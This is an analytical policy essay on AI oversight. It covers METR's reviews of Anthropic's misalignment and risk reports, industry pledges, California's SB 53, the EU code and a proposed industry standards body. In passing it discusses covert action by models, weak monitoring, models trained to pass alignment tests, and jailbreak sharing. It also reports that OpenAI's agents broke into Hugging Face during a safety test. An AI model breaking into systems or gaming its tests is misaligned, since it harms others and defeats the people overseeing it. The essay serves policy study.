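AI evaluators usually have weaker rights than TÜV had. An AI company can generally refuse them access, whereas a medical device maker cannot sell its product without a certificate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's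 timing, scope and publication.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

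Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they saw Anthropic's evidence as Anthropic had written it up. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic commented on the draft.

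Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

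These are serious criticisms to publish about a company that could have blocked them. They also make the headline less reassuring, because if a model is safe mainly because it lacks ability, its successor may not be safe. Anyone who had read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, which is a good reason to have outsiders read the private one.

METR (2026) had caught a plainer mistake in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

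### More access, more redactions

The terms changed in mid-October. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices, and the company gave up its veto over what they publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that it kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before the announcement and worked under the old terms.

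Two METR publications in November show what the new terms changed. They are *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| | October review | November publications |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
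| Anthropic's power over the text | Veto or redact anything | Redact information that was not public |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | In the research assessment, most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's conclusion | Risk probably low, mainly because capabilities were limited | Risk low, but models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July |

Anthropic said it was removing details that could speed up other AI developers. This is a legitimate concern, which chemical companies also raised about weapons inspectors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on evidence it had to leave out. But outsiders have to take more on trust than they did in October, because METR knows much more and they can check less of its reasoning.

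Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is in a fairly good financial position, having reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Operational independence will be harder to keep, because its team works in Anthropic's offices and on its equipment. The factory study also gives some reason to worry about auditors who return to the same client, though an evaluator who has never worked inside an AI company would probably miss a lot.

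The voluntary terms also leave two of the biggest gaps open. Anthropic picked METR and chose how much to show it, and no regulator has to act on METR's findings. If METR concluded that the risk was high, Anthropic would decide what to do.

### Grading how much an audit can show

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish light reviews from deep ones. At the lower levels, an auditor relies mostly on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for every frontier developer. Level 2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's word and an assessment of the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They want the leading developers to reach Level 2 soon. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception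 by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

By these definitions, METR's October review probably belongs near the bottom of the scale, and its November work somewhat higher. Such a label would have been useful in the PIP case, where surgeons couldn't tell from the certificate how little TÜV had examined.

The levels mostly describe access and thoroughness, so Brundage and colleagues propose separate rules on independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to companies and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as re-checks in Gujarat exposed inaccurate auditors. Audit findings would also lapse when their assumptions stopped being true, because a company can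 change a model within days of an audit.

They are less definite about payment, and say only that people should urgently explore alternatives to having the company pay. The Council on Foreign Relations' article compares company-funded evaluation to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that AI companies fund shared testing equipment but not the writing of the standards.

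A central fund with random assignment, as in Gujarat, would go further than either proposal, but it would be difficult to copy in AI for now. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw from in the first year of the experiment, while very few organisations can assess a frontier model, so a company would often know in advance who its auditor would be. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for such organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which could expect more work if audits became standard. That doesn't make their proposals wrong, but policymakers should also consult people without such an interest.

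Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to pass such tests. METR's reviews show that outsiders can still find errors and weak arguments, so access is worth having now. But the re-checks in Gujarat could expose a dishonest auditor because the law set a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of smoke. There is no equivalent number for misalignment, so a second team re-checking METR's work could only offer another expert opinion.

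## What have AI companies' voluntary forums and standards produced so far?

Most of what AI companies have set up together since 2023 depends on each company's consent, as does METR's work inside Anthropic. The companies have produced useful technical guidance, but they have not produced a joint rule that members cannot drop. The binding rules come from California and the European Union, whose lawmakers borrowed from the companies' own safety policies. The table places each arrangement on the four-step scale from a private code to a legal duty with independent inspection.

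| Arrangement | What holds a firm to it | Who checks | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Its own promise | Nobody outside | 1 |
| White House (2023) and Seoul (2024) pledges | Its reputation | Outside researchers, using public documents | 1 |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Law, with fines | Nobody systematically | The legal duty of step 4 without the inspection |
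| EU code for general-purpose AI (2025) | A legal advantage, with the AI Act behind it | The European Commission, since August 2026 | 3, moving towards 4 |
| European standards for high-risk AI | Nothing until the Commission recognises them | Nobody yet | Meant for step 3, not there as of February 2026 |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. By the end of July 2026 it had issued 18 short briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications* page. The earliest brief explained red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Later briefs covered thresholds for biological risk, outside assessments and the security of AI agents.

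In March 2025 the six members also agreed to share three kinds of information, listed on the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page: flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" that get around safeguards; attempts to steal or manipulate models; and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared all three, including collections of jailbreaks, and used them to improve their safeguards.

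That is probably a gain, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so each member benefits from hearing about it early. But Responsible Care achieved the same sort of cooperation on accidents, where safety was already in companies' interest. The Forum cannot make a member share anything, follow a brief or delay a release. The progress report gives no count of what each company contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether some members share little. The agreement also covered only the six members, so it left out Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026.

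In May 2026 the Forum argued, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, that governments should keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting, because companies would tell one another less if doing so could trigger a duty to tell a regulator. The worry is reasonable, but the Forum also proposed that the companies that must report incidents should help define what counts as one. A regulator that accepted both proposals would depend heavily on the companies to learn what had gone wrong.

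### How far companies kept their pledges

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on what their models could do, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

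A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish their security arrangements. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. Still, the White House had created no way to monitor the pledges, so outsiders had only public documents to use.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Responsible Care, by contrast, attracted the dirtier companies. The scores don't show that the Forum improved its members, because all six had signed in the first round and, as the biggest developers, had the most to write about.

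The pledges companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies, and later four more, agreed to publish a policy on how they would evaluate and limit severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had published no policy by late 2025.

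The 12 published policies committed companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, which is a more telling benchmark because the standards of nuclear power are harsh for a young industry.

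Much of the weakness came from vague wording. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". They often left unclear who had the final say. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let them all lower their standards together. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the documents promised, so a company may have behaved better or worse than its score suggests.

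Companies have since weakened their strongest promises. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, convened seven expert reviewers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the reviewers also noticed that five developers, including xAI, published or updated fuller safety policies as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. This fits the economists' view that voluntary measures respond to the threat of law, though companies also had newer and riskier models to write about.

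### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's retreat is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with two lists, one of what it plans to do whatever its competitors do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. A new roadmap contains goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The company also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. METR has been reviewing these reports.

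Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently claim they were safe, but the results did not show they were dangerous either. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that no company could meet the most demanding safeguards alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

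This is a free-rider problem, because a company that paused alone would lose ground to its rivals and might reduce the danger very little. Anthropic anticipated this in 2023 and hoped that governments would be ready to act by the time its models became that capable.

Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build the filters against chemical and biological weapons that it switched on in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. It also says those safeguards came at a reasonable cost. The company withdrew the pledge before meeting it became expensive.

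### California makes the promises enforceable

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter frontier AI bill in 2024, then signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An early draft would have let the attorney general write rules to update the law's definitions, but in the final version the Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

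| What large developers must do | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Anyone can read it, but nobody inspects the company |
| Publish a report before releasing a model, including whether a third party reviewed its risk work | Anyone can read it, but the law does not require the review |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger | State officials |
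| Send the state summaries of the risks from models used internally | State officials |

Incident reporting is probably the biggest change in practice. A Stanford group that tracks openness in AI found that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). But California exempts these reports from its public-records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), so outsiders will have nothing like the emissions records that let economists test Responsible Care.

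The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that makes $10 billion a year. Violations may also be hard to prove, because a company that wrote that it "may consider" pausing does not violate its framework by continuing. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A developer that fears fines therefore has a reason to promise less.

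Anthropic still dropped its pause pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect. It meets its legal duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the state may not have been able to enforce the company's scaling policy anyway.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement of SB 53 will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stronger rules, but even its opponents would find this point hard to dispute. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that the law created no dedicated regulator and no power to prohibit a release.

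Singer and colleagues defended the approach in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 review of SB 53's first year. They see the law as a way to collect evidence for later legislation, since regulating too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people unprotected. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The review leaves some basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

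The level of detail California requires may matter most. SB 53 could bind companies fairly tightly if officials insist on measurable commitments, but if they accept vague frameworks, it will mainly force companies to publish something. Experts move quickly between companies and government. Since the review, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

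### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced models. A voluntary code shows developers how to meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They started in September 2024 and worked through four groups involving nearly 1,000 companies, campaigners and academics. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

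Developers had better access than most to the drafting of the EU's AI Code of Practice, though they did not write it. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes in *Coded for Privileged Access* a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that the American government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object.

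This is good evidence of lobbying, but by itself it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen made the code look more favourable to industry by telling developers that it was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. But Meta refused to sign the final version. Its global affairs chief said the code went far beyond the Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*, so the lobbying evidently did not remove everything Meta disliked.

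The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not listed. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signing reduces paperwork and makes it easier to prove compliance, and that companies expected it to bring lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The signatories have formed a taskforce on how to apply the code, but the Commission's AI Office chairs it.

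Companies that refuse the code still have to obey the Act, which is the main difference from the White House and Seoul pledges. The Act's duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, that is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

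The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 people just before the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those with the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

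Requesting documents falls well short of inspection. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. If the AI Office starts testing models with its own staff, the European arrangement will reach the top of the scale.

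### The late standards for high-risk AI

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. For these uses, the Act sets broad requirements and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in June 2021 to write them. As with the toy standards, a company that follows one is presumed to comply, but only after the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

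It is hard to find out who writes these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that a few large companies dominated the committee. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no official statistics. The committee's list shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

The Commission pointed instead to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount also doesn't show who does most of the drafting.

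Some groups that are usually left out do have a say. A small-business association chairs the working group on risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives the confederation about €366,000 a year for standards work, but that has to cover all European standards, not just those on AI. In November 2026 the ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration in the Commission's oversight of the process, but did not rule on how much influence companies had (European Ombudsman, 2026).

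The Commission first asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced steps to speed up the work. Four months later the Commission told the ombudsman that it was "concerned by the delay" and had not yet cited any standard for the Act.

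Lawmakers then postponed the duties. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames their delay on a tight timetable, the need for consensus in one of the largest European committees in memory, and requests for standards on subjects that had no established practice. The committee also could not simply adopt an international standard. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and rejected it for one of the Act's main requirements because it uses a different concept of "risk". Lobbying does not explain the delay, though industry wanted more time and more than 40 large businesses backed a "Stop the Clock" petition in 2025.

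Governments were late too. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025.

Most likely, the work was hard, the standards slipped for ordinary reasons, and companies that already wanted a postponement then had a good argument for one. This creates a bad incentive even if nobody on the committee stalled on purpose. A fixed legal deadline gave companies that wanted certainty a reason to finish the standards quickly, but once a late standard could delay the law, companies that disliked the law had no reason to hurry. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards fail, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

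The code of practice, written under the same law, offers a rough comparison. Experts chosen by officials finished it in about ten months, and the duties it supports took effect on time. The comparison somewhat favors the code, which serves a small number of model developers and can be more general than a technical standard. Still, the comparison suggests that officials should be wary of making a legal duty wait for a committee they don't control.

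### The push for industry-led rules in Europe

On 2 September 2026, nine days after the AI Office sent its first requests, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported that leading developers wanted a bigger role in setting safety standards. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could deal with cybersecurity risks without a competitive "race to the bottom". Developers also wanted to coordinate how fast they build new models. At about the same time, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were planning the Standards Authority in the United States.

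The timing is suspicious because governments were scrutinising the companies over the recent hacking incidents. But the EU's law already applied, so the companies had more to gain from influencing how officials interpret it than from trying to forestall it. They may also be sincere about coordination. Anthropic had given up its pause pledge partly because it saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors raced ahead, and a shared limit would remove that objection. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also protect them from newcomers, so the EU would need to decide who may join, who sets the pace and whether the AI Office can overrule the companies.

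## Would the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI strengthen regulation?

As currently planned, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would strengthen regulation only if a law later gave its standards legal force. In Europe, developers are asking for a larger role under an AI Office that can already fine them. The American body would have no such office overseeing it, although the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published plans that include a role for the federal government.

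### How a federal plan became a private one

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and people from open-source AI. The body would choose benchmarks, and any developer whose model passed certain thresholds on them would count as a "Frontier Lab". At first, these labs would voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release so the body could test the model's cyber and biological capabilities and look for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the American market.

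Hassabis did not say who would decide whether the tests work well enough to become compulsory, or by when. The offshore oil industry's safety practice also began as a voluntary scheme that might become a rule, and it stayed voluntary for 17 years. Setting a date in law for the tests to become compulsory would reduce the risk of a similar delay, though it might also force companies to pass an immature test.

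Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees stock markets, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), carried by Claims Journal. Anthropic and OpenAI had their own reasons to want such a body. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily switch off its two best models, and OpenAI had changed a model at officials' request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and a standing body with published tests would at least have been more predictable.

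| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June | OpenAI and Anthropic publish separate plans for federal rules, eight days apart | Company documents |
| 14 July | Hassabis publishes his proposal | His own text |
| 17 July | Bloomberg describes the Treasury-backed plan | Unnamed sources |
| 27 August | The Information reports that a draft executive order has stalled | Unnamed people who had seen a draft |
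| 15 September | OpenAI says it is working with other developers on a standards body | Company statement |
| 24 September | The Information reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will go ahead without government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| 29 September | Six developers sign the White House accord | Public signing |

The draft order called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李 (2026) reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of The Information's later story, that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. Zuckerberg reportedly also advised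 Trump against the companies' own standards body, according to Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

If this account is right, the administration asked the companies to act first, so they did not choose a private body simply to forestall a law. But the request also delays federal action until three competitors agree. The EU's rules for high-risk AI have already been delayed by more than a year while a standards committee finished its work.

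Only the project's existence has been officially confirmed. Its name, functions and launch date of late 2026 or early 2027 come from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the plan. News outlets had reported no launch by early December.

The White House accord may have made the planned authority somewhat less urgent. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs had resisted a new regulator, signed. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that officials were weighing whether to give the accord legal force. Londono (2026), writing for the free-market Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*,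 welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation that left other questions open. One is timing, since the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors may pass before the new body exists to say which auditors are competent.

### What the body would do

李 reports that the planned body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. Spelling out how to carry out those promises could be quite valuable, since vague wording was the main weakness of the developers' published safety policies.

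The accreditation plan resembles the offshore oil industry's, but a federal bureau approved the oil industry's accrediting body and makes operators act on the audits. No agency would approve the AI body or make AI companies act on the audits, and Stan notes that the body's enforcement powers remain undefined.

The working group has not settled who would do the testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some frontier models. (In October the UK's AI Security Institute named its American partner as the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently CAISI under a new name.) Some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up and want to supplement its tests. Officials would see the results directly if CAISI did the testing, whereas verification by the companies' own body would not be independent,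 however good the testers were.

Tests shortly before release would also miss some of the danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, so a review of finished models might have come too late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states more generally that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

People under discussion for senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject very well, but the body would accredit auditors, and METR is one of the few organisations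 that could apply.

### What FINRA has that the AI body would lack

FINRA's members pay for it, but its power comes from federal law. A 1938 act let brokers' associations regulate their members under SEC oversight, and later legislation made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that trades with the public.

| | FINRA | The AI body, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Undecided |
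| Rules | The SEC must approve most of them and can change them | No government approval |
| Access | Staff can demand records and testimony | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, and expulsion, which closes the business | None set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | None set out |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Undecided |

The most important difference is that a broker expelled by FINRA cannot deal with the public, while a developer that left the AI body could keep selling its model unless customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on membership. The chemical distributors' code had force because manufacturers would stop trading with firms that did not meet it, but no group of AI buyers has yet offered to do the same.

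A body with few members might also hesitate to expel one, even if it had legal powers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can afford to lose any of them. But if three developers split a $300 million annual budget equally, expelling one would cost the body $100 million a year, and the decision would fall to that developer's two direct competitors.

FINRA's public seats exist because an earlier arrangement failed. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), also ran the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in most of the large Nasdaq shares they studied almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares would lose at least $250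 to that gap, compared with $125 if the gap were one eighth.

The SEC investigated and concluded in August 1996 that the NASD had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its boards, and to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The economists had found the problem because the prices were public, and the SEC could demand reform because it supervised the NASD. The AI body would have no supervisor, and much of the evidence it handled would be confidential.

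FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). One blog is weak evidence for a change this large. If the report is accurate, it suggests that safeguards adopted after a scandal can weaken within 30 years. It also shows the value of a supervisor, since FINRA needs the SEC's permission, while the AI body's founders could presumably rewrite its constitution themselves.

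### Speed and expertise

The best argument for the companies' plan is that government cannot yet do the job. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law argues, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that officials know less about AI than developers do, that rule-making is too slow, and that existing public institutions are badly suited to provide the investment that the science of testing needs. Hassabis wants the body to update its tests about every quarter, and eventually to write its own so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. A federal agency that had to consult the public on every revision could hardly work at that speed.

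Some supporters also distrust the government that would do the regulating. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on criteria it had not specified. ARI (2026) instead wants minimum federal standards for every large developer's safety framework. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator that the White House controls. This worry is reasonable under any president. But Gadinis's argument requires independence from both the White House and the companies, and the body that the three companies plan would be independent only of the White House.

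Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, is more sceptical. In *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026), he argues that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns against a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. FINRA's record gives him some support. Between 2003 and 2005 its predecessor, the NASD, heard from at least five sources that the Texas financier Allen Stanford might be running a fraud, yet his $7 billion scheme lasted until 2009. The SEC had suspected Stanford since 1997 and had not stopped him either, so the case is better evidence for having both an industry and a public regulator than for preferring a public one.

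### Five open questions

In July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer if its designers settled five questions. They were discussing a version that reported to the SEC. Most of the questions become harder to settle without government involvement.

A public majority on the board may not be enough to keep the Authority independent, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time, which Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift". The researchers want money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards. The three companies would have to find such a donor and then accept standards they had not paid for.

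A body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. FINRA has never had this problem. A private body would also find it hard to use classified information about threats, which CAISI can get from other agencies.

Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Frazier suggests that other countries may accept an independent system more readily than one the US government runs alone. Both could be right, since foreign governments may distrust the companies and the US government for different reasons.

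The authority could test only what companies agreed to show it, as METR's experience at Anthropic illustrates. The private plan has an advantage in hiring, because most people who can run these tests already work in industry, and companies can pay them more than government can.

Nguyen and colleagues share Cotra's doubt that anyone has a settled way to judge how dangerous a model is. The lack of one would be as much of a problem for a federal agency as for the Authority, but it does weaken the case for making any test compulsory soon.

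### Open models and smaller developers

The authority would write the benchmarks that decide which models count as "frontier". 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers will probably be outside the first round of evaluations, but that the standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. They would avoid the cost for now, but could later face rules they had no part in writing. Cohere's head, who called the plan a cartel, made roughly this complaint.

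Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, fit the scheme badly in another way. Hassabis wants developers to work with the body on serious weaknesses found after release. A company that runs its model on its own computers can quickly fix it for every user, but a developer that has published its model cannot recall the copies. A strict standard might therefore set stricter requirements for open models before release. This could be justified on safety grounds, but it could also benefit the founders, who mostly sell access to closed models.

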